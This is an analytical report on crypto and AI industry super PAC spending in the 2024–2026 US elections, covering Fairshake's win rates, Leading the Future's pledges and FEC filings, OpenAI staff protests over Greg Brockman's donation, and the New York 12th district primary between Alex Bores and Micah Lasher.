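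Tim Scott, the Republican who took over Brown's committee, told a crypto conference in August 2025 that the industry had "literally" put Moreno in the Senate. A crypto advocate told Mueller that the choice of races was meant to build a "mystique" so that nobody would dare oppose the industry.

Fairshake's record was open to question even during the 2024 campaign. Axios' *How Fairshake has shaken out so far* (2024) noted in June that CNBC had credited the group with coming out ahead in 33 of 35 races, while the trade publication CoinDesk counted only 20 wins in which it had played a role.

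### What Congress did next

The industry got one major law, the Genius Act, which Congress passed in 2025. It sets rules for stablecoins, digital tokens designed to keep a steady value, usually one dollar. Several members Fairshake had helped elect sat on the committees that drafted it. Randy Fine, a Florida Republican who had received $1.67 million in crypto support in a special election that spring, voted for it. But Trump and the Republican leadership also wanted the law, and Fine, who represents a safe Republican district, would probably have voted for it without crypto's help.

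The industry wanted the Clarity Act more. That bill would divide oversight of crypto between the SEC and the much smaller Commodity Futures Trading Commission and give the smaller agency most of the authority, according to NPR's *A Trump-backed crypto bill just suffered a bruising defeat in the Senate* (2026). Critics saw this as a way for the industry to escape serious supervision. The House passed a version in 2025. On September 15, 2026, the Senate voted 49 to 50 on taking up the bill, 11 votes short of the 60 needed, according to CBS News' *Senate fails to advance Clarity Act amid Democratic concerns about crypto bill* (2026).

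Not one Democrat voted for the CLARITY Act, although the industry had regularly threatened to repeat what it did in Ohio (Davis-Diver, 2026, *The Big Crypto Whiff*). Slotkin and Gallego did not vote for it, though the industry had spent about $20 million supporting them two years earlier. Neither did Jon Ossoff of Georgia, who was up for re-election in a closely divided state. A handful of Republicans also opposed the bill, some because they worried about lending by community banks. The bill will expire on January 3, 2027, unless Congress passes it first (Daodu, 2026, *Does the CLARITY Act Die on January 3?*).

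The industry gained fairly little from the fear its campaign created. The campaign may have made senators more polite about crypto and more willing to negotiate, and it helped with a bill that already had support. But fear wasn't enough when the industry needed Democrats to do something their own party opposed.

### How a win rate misleads

Fairshake responded to the Senate vote within days by confirming that it would spend $30 million to defeat Brown, who was running to return to the Senate in an Ohio special election (the timing is from Raw Story's *Panicked crypto bros lash out against familiar foe* (2026)). A month later it added $9 million, which took its total there above $55 million and made Ohio its biggest target of the cycle by far, according to a Politico report quoted in Political Wire's *Crypto Megadonors Up Spending to Beat Sherrod Brown* (2026).

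Brown won. According to *Crypto PACs spent $170 million on the midterms* (Grigera Naón, 2026), crypto super PACs together spent $64 million on the race, with more than $40 million supporting the Republican, Jon Husted, and $24 million opposing Brown. White calls the total the most the industry has ever spent on a single race. Fairshake spent about $56.6 million of it.

After the election, a Fairshake spokesman told an industry newsletter that the network had backed the winner in 86 of its 93 races. White grouped the races by how close they were.

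| Measure of Fairshake's 2026 record | Result |
|---|---|
| Fairshake's own count | 86 of 93 won (92%) |
| Its candidate was a clear or likely favorite | 74 of 74 won |
| Competitive races, including primaries | 10 of 18 won (56%) |
| Competitive general elections only | 1 of 4 won |
| Share of its $154.5 million that backed losers | about half |

White counts 84 wins in 92 races, slightly fewer than Fairshake does. A group with this list of candidates should expect to win around 90 percent of its races even if its ads had no effect. The 74 favorites would still have won, and if the 18 competitive races were coin flips, Fairshake's candidates would have won nine of them, for a total of 83 wins, one fewer than the actual result. The coin flip is a crude assumption, because White's charts group underdogs with the competitive races, and Fairshake's money may well have decided one or two of them.

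The 92 percent win rate also counts every race equally, however much Fairshake spent on it. Ohio took more than a third of Fairshake's money but counts as one loss out of 93, with the same weight as a win in a safe seat where Fairshake bought a $100,000 ad for a member of Congress.

A low win rate would not prove much either. A group that only entered close races might lose half of them and still have changed more results than one that never lost. The effect of the money is the difference between how the candidates did and how they would have done without it, which a list of winners doesn't show. The share of competitive races won is a better measure than the overall win rate, but it doesn't show that difference either.

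Crypto's money did better in primaries. Industry super PACs spent $48.5 million in competitive primaries and runoffs, and $30.8 million of it backed winners. Their failures there included about $10 million spent to stop Juliana Stratton, the Illinois Democrat who went on to win a Senate seat. In November, Fairshake won only one competitive general election, in Nebraska, where it spent $13.5 million against Dan Osborn, an independent who had spoken well of crypto. His opponent, Pete Ricketts, was already on the Banking Committee.

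Some of the November losses were bad luck. Fairshake had become less bipartisan than its 2024 reputation suggested. It spent $74.8 million supporting Republicans, $30.5 million supporting Democrats, $35.7 million opposing Democrats and nothing opposing Republicans. With that balance, its record was bound to look bad in a year when Democrats won nearly everywhere, just as it had looked better than it deserved to in 2024, when Republicans did well.

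The industry can also later oppose a candidate it helped elect. Fairshake spent almost $2.5 million in 2024 to help elect Shomari Figures, an Alabama Democrat, who made crypto part of his platform after that year's primary. In 2026 crypto groups spent more than $200,000 to oppose him and help his Republican opponent, but Figures won.

### What Leading the Future copied

When Leading the Future announced itself in August 2025, Fairshake still looked close to unbeatable. On August 26, Moore (2025) wrote in *AI Industry Picks up Crypto's Big Money Playbook*, an article for the investigative news site Sludge, that there was "no missing" where the new group had got its plan.

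Moore first points to the overlap in backers. Andreessen Horowitz, which had funded Fairshake, was now launching Leading the Future with OpenAI's Greg Brockman. The investor Ron Conway, a Democratic donor, had given Fairshake $500,000 and then broken with it in a furious email over its ads for Moreno. A year later he was helping to fund Leading the Future alongside Andreessen Horowitz. The AI group also had new backers, including the Palantir co-founder Joe Lonsdale and the AI search company Perplexity.

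The two groups' staff also overlapped. Josh Vlasto, one of the two people running Leading the Future, had been a spokesperson for Fairshake since 2023 and had earlier worked for the Democrats Chuck Schumer and Andrew Cuomo. The other, Zac Moffatt, ran a Republican digital firm. Leading the Future said it would combine federal and state super PACs with 501(c)(4) nonprofits. Fairshake's similar network includes the Cedar Innovation Foundation, a nonprofit that does not disclose its donors. The foundation has used Vlasto as its spokesman but denies any formal connection to Fairshake. Leading the Future also planned to publish scorecards of candidates, as Stand With Crypto had.

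Politicians can learn from scorecards in advance what will get them support and what will get them attacked, and it helps if the grades look fair. Not everyone thought they were fair in 2024. Mike Rogers, the Republican who lost to Slotkin in Michigan despite having come to support crypto, complained that a candidate could apparently go from an F to an A for $3 million.

Moore rightly reported the $100 million as Leading the Future's own claim. Announcing the figure was part of the method, since a fund frightens candidates only if they have heard of it. *Crypto, AI, and AIPAC Set up to Smash Super PAC Spending Records* (Moore, 2026) reports that Leading the Future had $50 million in the bank at the end of 2025, while Fairshake had $191 million. A fairer comparison is with the $85 million Fairshake had at about the same point in its own first campaign. Leading the Future had a little over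 half that amount.

Moore wrote about plans, and a year later Duong compared what the two networks had done and found that they were still similar. Both sent money through separate affiliates for each party and spent heavily in primaries, usually in the party likely to win the seat and often on candidates who were already ahead. Most of their advertising was about subjects other than crypto or AI. In Illinois, Leading the Future's Democratic arm, Think Big, promoted Jesse Jackson Jr. and Melissa Bean for having voted for the Affordable Care Act, the 2010 health insurance law. The networks also worked on some of the same races, such as the New York primary of the Democrat Ritchie Torres.

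### Voters with opinions and opponents with money

Leading the Future copied Fairshake's model faithfully, but that model was built for crypto. Piper (2026) argues in *The spectacular failure of the first AI Super PAC* that Fairshake succeeded because most voters weren't paying attention to crypto, whereas Americans are starting to care intensely about AI. On this view, Leading the Future's strategy depended on voters not seeing its own donors' technology as important.

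Most of Leading the Future's ads do not mention AI, so viewers' opinions of AI need not hurt them. Those opinions start to matter when a group such as Guardrails Alliance tells voters who paid for the ads.

In AI, both sides had money to spend on campaigns. Crypto's critics in 2024 had no fund comparable to the industry's, and no large group of crypto insiders was paying to elect people who wanted stricter rules. AI companies and their employees disagree about regulation, and some of them funded Public First. Fortune (2026) reported that in the March primary for an open House seat in Illinois, Think Big spent more than $1 million for Jackson, who lost, and Public First's Democratic arm spent about $1 million against him. In New York's 12th district, according to Fortune, the safety side's super PACs spent $19 million to support Alex Bores, and Leading the Future spent $8 million to oppose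 him.

Spending by AI safety groups weakens both the effect of Leading the Future's ads and its threat to candidates who support AI regulation. Candidates who crossed Fairshake in 2024 could expect to face millions of dollars in opposition spending without outside help, whereas those who cross Leading the Future may attract millions in support. For some politicians, that makes regulating AI look like a way to raise money.

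Piper's argument appeared the day before Bores lost, so "spectacular failure" was a little premature. Voters' interest in AI also can't explain why Fairshake did so badly in 2026 with the same method. Crypto may have become less obscure by then, since White argues that the Trump family's crypto ventures had soured the public on the industry. Or the method may never have been as strong as it looked, and Leading the Future may have copied a method whose record was largely safe seats and one big win in Ohio.

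The two networks responded differently when their best-known targets lost. Fairshake claimed credit for Brown's 2024 defeat almost immediately. After Bores lost, Vlasto told Axios only that Leading the Future would keep backing candidates who supported a national framework with "strong and smart guardrails." In a news report republished by the advocacy group Encode, a person familiar with Leading the Future's strategy said it was unlikely to run another negative campaign on that scale. Without such campaigns, candidates who favor regulation have much less to fear from Leading the Future, however much money it has.

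## What became of Leading the Future's $100 million

Leading the Future received about three-quarters of the $100 million, nearly all of it by the end of March 2026. In mid-October, three weeks before the election, it probably still had close to half of what it had received.

### Two promises of $50 million

Leading the Future launched in August 2025 as a $100 million network, although its donors had not yet paid in that much. Fortune (2025) reported at the time that it would follow the approach to regulation taken by David Sacks, then President Trump's adviser on AI and crypto.

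Leading the Future's year-end report to the FEC covers August 15 to December 31, 2025, and lists $50.1 million in donations. Andreessen Horowitz gave $25 million on August 22. The report lists that gift and then each founder's half of it, so adding up every line counts the $25 million twice. Greg and Anna Brockman gave $12.5 million each on September 12, and Perplexity gave $100,000.

*OpenAI President Reportedly Pulls Support From Controversial AI Super PAC* (Yildirim, 2026) reports, citing the super PAC, that the Brockmans had promised $50 million in total. Andreessen Horowitz and its founders gave another $25 million in the first quarter of 2026, which brought their total to $50 million. The $100 million in the launch announcement was probably the sum of two $50 million commitments. If so, the firm and its founders paid in full and the Brockmans paid half.

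These four people supplied $75 million of the $75.8 million that the network's three main super PACs had received by early July. If one couple changed their minds, the network could lose a quarter of its planned fund.

### How $50 million became $125 million

In early 2026 Leading the Future announced that it had raised $125 million in the second half of 2025 and had $70 million in cash. The news outlet NOTUS reported that both figures included affiliated super PACs and nonprofits. The totals in FEC filings were much lower. Bloomberg Government's *Andreessen, Horowitz Fuel AI Industry’s $51 Million Midterm Haul* (2026) put the super PACs' combined receipts at $50.8 million and their cash at $49.6 million.

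That leaves about $74 million that the super PACs had not received. Some of it must have gone to nonprofits, since the announced cash was $20 million more than the super PACs held. But if the nonprofits had received all $74 million, they would have had to spend about $54 million before New Year. In late October, the network's nonprofit, Build American AI, was only preparing its first campaign, which Axios' *AI industry-backed group to spend millions pushing regulation agenda* (2025) described as a multimillion-dollar effort.

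Unpaid pledges fit the numbers better. The two main donors apparently still owed $50 million between them at the end of 2025. Without that money, the nonprofits would have raised about $24 million, spent about $4 million and kept $20 million, which matches the announced cash.

The next announcement supports this explanation. In April, the network put its total at more than $140 million, and Axios reported that the lead super PAC had received $25 million in the first quarter. If the network had already received all of the earlier $125 million, the new total should have been at least $150 million. The network had probably counted some or all of Andreessen Horowitz's second $25 million before receiving it.

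A group can reasonably mention a firm commitment when it describes its plans, and Andreessen Horowitz seems to have kept its promise. But judging by the arithmetic, the announcements also appear to have counted the Brockmans' second $25 million, which never came.

Leading the Future's announced list of donors doesn't match its filings well. The super PAC named the investor Joe Lonsdale among its main donors for 2025, according to NOTUS, but its year-end report does not list him. Lonsdale may have given to a nonprofit or only made a pledge. Perplexity was on the same list, although its $100,000 was only about 0.2 percent of the super PAC's donations that year.

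| Date | Announced by the network | Received, from FEC filings | Cash on hand, from FEC filings |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | $100 million | n/a | n/a |
| End of 2025 | $125 million, with affiliates and nonprofits | $50.8 million (all its super PACs) | $49.6 million (all its super PACs) |
| End of March 2026 | more than $140 million, with affiliates | $75.5 million (lead super PAC) | $51.1 million (lead super PAC) |
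| End of June 2026 | n/a | $75.8 million (three super PACs) | $31.5 million (lead super PAC) |

### The groups that spent the money

By the end of March, the lead super PAC had paid out $24.4 million, almost all of it to other parts of the network. In early June, Transformer still showed no independent expenditures for the super PAC itself. Think Big, which supports Democrats, and American Mission, which supports Republicans, each received $5 million on December 15 and another $5 million on February 24. A state committee called American Mission Florida got $3 million, and Build American AI got $500,000. The lead super PAC spent about $900,000 on its own running costs, including consultants, lawyers and an $89,000 poll.

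The lead super PAC's cash fell from $51.1 million to $31.5 million, mostly because it gave Think Big and American Mission another $10 million each in the second quarter.

Think Big's record shows most clearly how the network used its money. Transformer's *Think Big* lists $18.8 million in independent expenditures through December 1. Of that, $8.2 million went to opposing Alex Bores in New York, and the other $10.6 million went to supporting 16 House candidates, 11 of them sitting members of Congress.

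| Democrats with the most support from Think Big | Amount |
|---|---|
| Jesse Jackson Jr., Illinois | $1.43 million |
| Melissa Bean, Illinois | $1.14 million |
| Ben McAdams, Utah | $1.13 million |
| Ritchie Torres, New York | $1.12 million |
| Joseph Morelle, New York | $986,000 |
| Daniel Koh, Massachusetts | $705,000 |

Advocacy groups had asked five Democrats by name to disavow the network's endorsement. Think Big bought ads for only one of them, Yvette Clarke. The network might have helped the others in ways these filings don't show, but Guardrails Alliance seems to have attacked Jimmy Gomez over an endorsement that brought him no Think Big ads. Other Democrats have good reason to ask what an endorsement comes with before they accept it.

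On the Republican side, American Mission worked in some of the same races as the safety groups. Its *24/48 Hour Report of Independent Expenditures* (2026) lists $220,617 in June for advertising and text messages supporting Kevin Hern, who was running for the Senate in Oklahoma. Public First's Republican super PAC spent $808,000 supporting him. The two networks disagree about state AI laws, so at least one of them probably either misjudged how Hern would vote or cared more about his goodwill than about his vote.

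Late in the campaign, the network added a data center group, Building the Future, which spent $2.51 million, all supporting Darline Graham, the Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina. The group had reported no donations through September 30, and Transformer still listed no donors for it in early December. Another committee in the network, Race for the Future, had not raised or spent anything by the end of March.

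Axios reported that Build American AI would run issue ads promoting the industry's legislative program in Congress and the states. The network's full effort on AI policy was therefore larger than its super PACs' accounts suggest, though outsiders cannot calculate by how much.

### Twenty-five wins in 28 races

By early July, 25 of the 28 candidates the network backed had won their primaries. In April, Axios reported that the group was pleased with its early results and planned to enter more races.

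The figure has the same weakness as Fairshake's win rate. The 11 incumbents Think Big supported, including Torres and Clarke, were likely to win without its help. They received about $5.9 million of the $10.6 million it spent supporting candidates.

Jackson's race in Illinois was a better test because the seat was open. Think Big spent more to help Jackson, a Democrat, than it spent on any other candidate, but his race was one of only three losses. Public First's $1 million of ads against him may have contributed, though it is impossible to say whether he would have won without them.

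The 25 wins exclude Bores' defeat because the network opposed him rather than backing a candidate. Counting it would improve the network's record when measured by spending, because the $8.2 million campaign against him was larger than Think Big's seven biggest support campaigns combined.

The count also leaves out any politicians who avoided the subject of AI for fear of becoming the next target. That effect could have been large even if every candidate Leading the Future backed had lost.

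### $20 million or $34 million

Leading the Future received no new donations from July through September. Hashim and Irwin reported on October 16 that the network had spent $28.4 million and that it and its affiliated PACs had more than $20 million left. Two weeks later, Sledge's analysis in The Intercept put the network's cash at $34 million. Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026) repeats that figure.

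The two accounts differ by as much as $14 million, but the filings allow a rough check. The calculation below subtracts the money known to have left the super PACs from everything they had received by early July. For Think Big, it counts all payments through October 14, not just ads. For American Mission, it uses the $13.8 million of ad spending that Molly White had counted by October 12.

| Network account, mid-October 2026 | Amount |
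|---|---|
| Received by the three super PACs | $75.8 million |
| Paid out by Think Big | −$23.1 million |
| Spent by American Mission on ads | −$13.8 million |
| Sent to American Mission Florida | −$3.0 million |
| Given to Build American AI | −$0.5 million |
| Lead super PAC's running costs through March | −$0.9 million |
| Estimated balance | $34.5 million |

That is very close to The Intercept's $34 million. The estimate leaves out American Mission's overhead and the lead super PAC's costs after March, which would lower it, and some interest, which would raise it. But the balance would be just over $20 million only if about $14 million more had left the network without appearing in these figures.

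The lower number may be the balance of the lead super PAC alone. That PAC had $31.5 million at the end of June and later sent $4.5 million to Think Big. Giving a few million more to American Mission would have reduced its balance to the low $20 millions. Hashim and Irwin describe their figure as covering the whole network, so if this explanation is right, they or the disclosures they used left out some of the affiliates' money.

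Think Big had paid out $23.1 million by October 14, at least $4.3 million more than its independent expenditures through December 1. The difference could include overhead, fees, advance payments or gifts to other committees. Think Big reported paying nearly all of its money to one company. Campaign Legal Center's *AI Industry-Funded Super PACs Unlawfully Evaded Transparency Rules, CLC Alleges* alleges that this practice violates disclosure rules.

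After the election, Stan, citing *WIRED*, reported that the network was ending the cycle with just over $20 million. The article appeared on November 5, four weeks before the next regular FEC reports were due, so the figure must have come from the October filings, the network itself or an estimate. It could easily be the same $20 million that Hashim and Irwin had already reported.

Stan also puts the network's spending on the general election at about $10 million. Even if the network paid all of it after mid-October, its balance would have fallen only from $34 million to about $24 million. It had spent $7.4 million on general election races by October 26, some of it before the October reports closed, so the balance on election day was probably between $24 million and $30 million, unless the network also sent several million dollars to state races or its nonprofit.

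Those published balances all predate the post-general reports. Trump's super PAC spent $471 million, nearly all its cash, according to Political Wire's *Trump’s Super PAC Spent Nearly All Its Cash* (2026). Leading the Future kept a remarkably large share of its money in a year when control of Congress was at stake, though a super PAC that expects to influence the next election has a reason to save.

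### The protest at OpenAI

The best-documented loss was the Brockmans' second $25 million. *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation* (Stan, 2026) reported that Brockman told OpenAI's staff at the end of September that he had no plans to give the money, calling the matter "so much of a distraction." The super PAC had never received the money, so it had nothing to return, although some articles described this as a withdrawn donation.

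The decision followed protests from OpenAI employees. In *How employees forced OpenAI's president to back down*, Lovely (2026) drew on internal Slack messages and credited the staff with making Brockman change course. Hashim and Irwin wrote that Brockman and Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs and a co-founder of Leading the Future, had underestimated how angry their employees would be. They also attributed part of the backlash to reporting by their own publication, Transformer, so they are not neutral on that point.

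Brockman donated his own money, but OpenAI employees had practical reasons to care because the public did not always separate him from the company. The QuitGPT boycott, for example, told people that ChatGPT was behind the super PAC. Staff therefore had to answer for a political campaign they had not chosen, and some were paying to oppose it.

Brockman, as OpenAI's president, could ignore criticism from rival donors fairly easily, but it was harder to ignore the people who build the company's products, especially when competitors would like to hire them. That gave OpenAI's staff influence over political money that their own donations could not buy. By the end of March, employees had given candidates a little over $300,000, about 1 percent of the $25 million that Brockman decided not to give.

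The protest cannot fully explain the lack of donations, because large donations had effectively stopped six months before Brockman announced his decision. He announced it around the last day of a quarter in which nobody had given anything. Contributions from named donors in the lead super PAC's filings already totaled $75.1 million at the end of March, and Citation Needed's total for the network was still $75.1 million in the summer.

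### Why other donors did not replace the money

Andreessen Horowitz may have finished paying what it promised. Its founders could afford to give more, but the super PAC had $31.5 million in the bank at midyear and was not spending quickly. Another large gift would have been hard to justify before the network had used the earlier ones.

Hashim and Irwin reported that Ron Conway's spokesman, Jay Carney, said in mid-October that Conway regretted giving to the operation at all. Conway's $500,000 to Think Big was less than 1 percent of the network's money. But he was one of its few prominent Democratic donors, and a network that claims to work with both parties can't easily replace him. Hashim thinks Leading the Future repeated Fairshake's mistake of recruiting donors from both parties and then alienating some of them with partisan moves.

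By April, Sacks was backing a separate nonprofit, Innovation Council Action, which planned to grade lawmakers on their support for Trump's AI program, according to Axios. Republican donors who wanted to help the president's allies could give there instead, and had less reason to give to Leading the Future, which also bought ads for Democrats. The two groups were plainly competing for similar supporters, but nobody has shown that the new one took money away from Leading the Future, since nonprofits do not have to disclose their donors.

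Public opinion probably also made donors more cautious. Rick Claypool of the watchdog group Public Citizen told Sledge that the companies had underestimated how much people disliked data centers and unwanted AI products. Hashim blamed the network's policy choices too, arguing that recent incidents involving AI systems had made it untenable to override state laws without an equivalent federal standard. Both men are critics of the network, but OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had much less reason to exaggerate its failure, and he also said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working, according to Stan.

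Hashim and Irwin described the network as in "dire straits" that month, which was a fair description of its political position but not of its finances. Leading the Future had more cash than it would spend on the general election, so the missing donations are unlikely to have forced it to cancel ads. The shortfall matters more for 2028, when the network will start with a smaller fund than it had hoped and will have to persuade new donors that its first campaign was worth the money.

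### The network's own account

Leading the Future has described its strategy as slow and bipartisan. In July its spokesperson Jesse Hunt told Axios that its money would help it build "a deep bench of pro-innovation champions." Its leaders, Zac Moffatt and Josh Vlasto, said they chose candidates for their commitment to a national framework that would create jobs and protect families. Spending on safe seats makes sense under the strategy they describe.

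The network also argues that the Senate's 60-vote rule means it has to support politicians from both parties. That answers the complaint that a group funded partly by Trump's allies should not have helped Democrats.

The argument would be more convincing if the network had put its Democratic money into the Senate. All 16 Democrats whom Think Big supported were running for the House, where a simple majority can pass a bill. A few of them might become senators one day, and support from House Democrats can make a bill look more bipartisan, which may make some senators more willing to vote for it. But neither possibility brings the network much closer to 60 Senate votes in the next Congress.

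In the autumn, the network also spent $200,000 supporting Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican who had co-sponsored the AI Kill Switch Act. Hashim and Irwin cited this as evidence of how far it had strayed from its original mission of discouraging AI regulation.

Leading the Future says it wants federal rules, so a more charitable explanation is that its leaders saw Moran as a Republican who might help write them and agree to override state laws. Even so, candidates could no longer tell from the network's choices whether supporting tough AI legislation would bring attacks or help. Bores had sponsored an AI safety law and faced $8.2 million in opposition, while Moran had co-sponsored a federal bill and received support.

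## The House primary in New York's 12th district

The race between Alex Bores and Micah Lasher for a safe Democratic seat in Manhattan drew more AI money than any other contest of the cycle. The 12th district runs from 14th Street to the top of Central Park and has the highest income per person in the country, according to NPR. It has more than six times as many Democrats as Republicans (Campbell and Wuthmann, 2026, *Micah Lasher wins crowded Democratic primary for Manhattan U.S. House seat*).

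Bores, a state legislator from the East Side, entered the primary in October 2025. He had spent nearly a decade in the tech industry, including time at the data company Palantir, and had co-sponsored the RAISE Act, New York's AI safety law. Lasher, a state legislator from the West Side, was the retiring Jerry Nadler's chosen successor. Jack Schlossberg, a grandson of President John F. Kennedy, had a large social media following. George Conway, a former Republican activist, promised to impeach President Trump.

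### The announcement and the fundraising

In *Alex Bores*, an essay for *The Nation*, Bores (2026) recalled that a caller told him on November 16 that an AI super PAC had made him its main target and would spend "millions" against him. The heads of Leading the Future confirmed it the next morning. They said his "ideological and politically motivated legislation" would "handcuff" the country's lead in AI, according to Newsio's *AI industry-backed super PAC targets New York Democrat* (2025). Three weeks later, the network raised its pledge to at least $10 million. Bores wrote that its founders had publicly said they wanted to "make an example" of him.

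The legislature had passed the RAISE Act by then, but Governor Kathy Hochul had not yet signed or vetoed it. The announcement therefore showed her and legislators what supporters of such a law could expect.

Bores quickly turned the attack into a fundraising appeal, according to Particle.news' *AI-Backed Super PAC Targets N.Y. Lawmaker Behind RAISE Act in First Move*. He also mockingly thanked the super PAC for its "partnership" in drawing attention to AI regulation. In a reply quoted by Common Dreams, he said the industry was "telling on" itself if it was scared of people who understood its business. By June he was calling the money spent against him "a credential."

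His campaign had raised $3.65 million by June 3, about $1 million more than Lasher's. Nobody has published an estimate of how much of it the attacks brought in. Transformer listed 122 gifts from employees of Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Microsoft and Meta. They were worth about $357,000, about a tenth of the campaign's total, and included $57,500 from OpenAI employees.

### What the ads said

Think Big, Leading the Future's Democratic arm, spent nearly $120,000 in December on its first ad, which was about a "chaotic patchwork" of state AI laws. Its second ad, in late January, cost $326,000 and was about immigration.

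Palantir supplies software to Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), the agency that carries out deportations. In the new ad, Think Big accused Bores of making hundreds of thousands of dollars from "building and selling the tech for ICE," according to City & State's *Alex Bores vs. AI in NY-12* (2026). In a version that Wright described for CNN, the narrator said, "ICE is powered by Bores' tech." The subject suited a liberal district. Federal agents had killed two people in Minneapolis, and Lasher traveled there the same weekend to join the protests.

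Bores' campaign sent Think Big and the TV stations letters demanding that they stop running the ad, which it called false and defamatory. Bores said that he had never worked on the ICE contract and had left Palantir because of it. City & State had found that he worked there while the company held the contract, and that the controversy over it began well before he left. An opponent could fairly raise this, but it falls well short of showing that Bores built anything for ICE.

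The ad also exposed Think Big to a charge of hypocrisy, since Joe Lonsdale, one of the network's donors, co-founded Palantir. Josh Vlasto, speaking for the network, said Lonsdale had given to American Mission, its arm for Republican races, and not to Think Big. That would explain why the lead super PAC's year-end report does not list Lonsdale, but it would be unlikely to reassure Manhattan Democrats.

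Bores' supporters exaggerated too. *Consider supporting Alex Bores*, an appeal on the Effective Altruism Forum, claimed that the network's attack ads never mentioned his support for AI safety, although the first ad was about that. It also described the super PAC as sponsored by Palantir, when the known link is a donation from one of the company's co-founders.

By June, Think Big had turned to attacking Bores over his backers. Fortune (2026) reported that three of the five commercials in one break of a televised debate on June 4 were about him. In one, Think Big said that corporate interests had "bought and sold" him. The other two supported him. In one of these, a robotic voice played the part of an AI super PAC that Trump's biggest donors had paid to "destroy Alex Bores." The second presented him as a champion of the working class.

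### How the safety groups answered

Public First's Democratic arm, Jobs and Democracy, entered the race in February with $450,000, three months after Leading the Future named its target. Think Big had already spent $1.1 million by then, according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic-Backed Group Jumps Into New York Congressional Race* (2026). Leading the Future's side was still outspending its opponents by about three to one in early March, according to Transformer's *Both sides claim the lead in AI’s high-stakes midterm race*.

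Support for Bores grew much faster in the spring, when the crypto billionaire Chris Larsen's super PAC and Dream NYC joined in. Larsen said he got involved because of "OpenAI's threats to make examples of candidates," according to the Associated Press report *A New York House primary has become an AI industry family feud* (Brown, Izaguirre and Riccardi, 2026). Guardrails Alliance added its two videos in the last week.

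The final totals below come from Transformer's tracker and from Rogelberg (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war*.

| Date | Spent against Bores | Spent for Bores | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 19 | $1.1 million | $450,000 | Bloomberg Law |
| Early March | $1.95 million | $602,000 | Transformer |
| June 4 | $4.17 million | $5.50 million | Transformer |
| June 17 | $7.6 million | over $10 million, plus Larsen's money | Brown and colleagues |
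| Final | $8.2 million | about $19 million | Transformer; Rogelberg |

About half of the money against Bores and more than two-thirds of the money for him appeared in filings after June 4, less than three weeks before the vote. The tracker lagged somewhat, so the true shares are a little lower. Jobs and Democracy's total alone rose from $3 million to about $15 million. It could afford this because Public First Action sent it nearly $10 million between April and June, and the network's bipartisan super PAC sent another $3.3 million, according to Axios.

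This was late for a group whose supporters believed in early ads. By June, most people in the district who were going to hear of Bores probably already had.

### Reconciling the totals

Published figures for the race run from $8 million to $39 million. They cover different groups, and some are for one side only.

*AI super PACs lost their biggest general election bet of the midterms* (Stan, 2026) reports spending of more than $8.1 million against Bores (by Think Big) and about $15 million for him (by Jobs and Democracy). Rogelberg's total for Bores is higher, at $19 million, because it includes every safety super PAC. Adding Larsen's $3.3 million, at least $900,000 from Dream NYC and Guardrails' $250,000 to the $15 million gives about $19.4 million. On the night of the primary, City & State's *Micah takes Manhattan* (2026) cited a Politico tally of about $18 million, which covered only the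 groups linked to Anthropic and Larsen.

| Figure | Who spent it | For or against Bores | Source and date |
|---|---|---|---|
| $8.1 million | Leading the Future | against | Stan, November 5 |
| $15 million | Public First | for | Stan, November 5 |
| $18 million | groups linked to Anthropic and Larsen | for | Politico, in City & State, June 23 |
| $19 million | all safety super PACs | for | Rogelberg, June 26 |
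| $21.3 million | the two big networks | both | Sledge, October 29 |
| over $23 million | groups linked to OpenAI and Anthropic | both | NPR, late June |
| $27 million | all AI super PACs | both | Rogelberg, June 26 |
| over $29 million | all AI and tech groups | both | NPR, late June |
| over $39 million | all outside groups | all candidates | Campbell and Wuthmann, June 23 |

Sledge found $21.3 million in FEC records for the two networks together, the only figure that doesn't match the others. Stan's two numbers add up to just over $23 million, which agrees with NPR. Timing can't explain the gap of almost $2 million, because Sledge published four months after the primary. Sledge may have left out some reports or treated amended ones differently. The higher figure seems more reliable, since Jobs and Democracy's total in December still implied about $15 million for Bores.

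The gap between $29 million and $39 million is explained by the $10 million that Michael Bloomberg, the former New York City mayor, gave to a super PAC supporting Lasher, who used to work for him.

Leading the Future's reported ad spending was about $1.8 million less than it had pledged. On election night, Bores said his opponents had spent "over $10 million," which matches what they had pledged but is more than they reported in their filings.

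### The result

Lasher won on June 23 with 38.9 percent of the vote. Bores got 34.9 percent, Schlossberg 10.9 percent, the scientist Nina Schwalbe 7.2 percent, and Conway 6.1 percent. Lasher beat Bores by 4,303 votes out of almost 108,000. The safety groups had spent roughly $500 for every vote Bores received.

Lasher won the Upper West Side comfortably, as expected, and did surprisingly well on the Upper East Side, part of which Bores represented in the state legislature. Bores did best in the younger neighborhoods farther south.

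In his victory speech, Lasher told "the two big AI companies" that had taken an interest in the seat, "I won't be taking my cues from either of you." He won the general election in November.

### What the polls can show

Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the AI safety group Encode, told Axios that Bores was polling in single digits before Leading the Future got involved, and that the backlash brought him "within a few thousand votes" of Congress. Piper also wrote that Bores had gained support under attack. NPR found that the ads and mailers seemed mainly to have raised his profile in a crowded field.

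The ten published polls can't be used to check Calvin's starting point, because the earliest is from early February, after Think Big had run two ads. That poll had Bores at 9 percent.

Comparing polls by different firms is also risky. In the last week of February, Leading the Future's poll had Bores at 11 percent, third among the candidates and behind undecided voters, while Public First's had him leading with 20 percent. Sampling error alone is unlikely to explain a nine-point gap, so the pollsters probably differed in whom they reached or how they asked. Treating the two polls as a trend would suggest that Bores surged in about two days.

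Two firms published polls both in late winter and in May, which allows a fairer comparison.

| Poll | Bores | Lasher | Schlossberg |
|---|---|---|---|
| GQR, February 25 – March 2 | 11% | 11% | 25% |
| GQR, May 12–14 | 26% | 23% | 14% |
| Hart Research, March 9–13 | 19% | 14% | 22% |
| Hart Research, May 6–9 | 21% | 20% | 17% |
| Emerson College, May 16–17 | 20% | 22% | 11% |
| Result, June 23 | 34.9% | 38.9% | 10.9% |

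Bores gained 15 points in GQR's polls and 2 in Hart's. Lasher, whom neither AI network attacked, gained 12 in GQR's and 6 in Hart's. The backlash could explain Bores's gains but not Lasher's, which were about as large. A simpler explanation for much of both increases is that undecided voters and some of Schlossberg's early supporters moved to the two candidates who looked most likely to win.

In the spring, Bores remained a viable candidate in the polls despite the attacks. The polls can't establish whether the attacks helped or hurt him, because safety groups were advertising for him over the same months.

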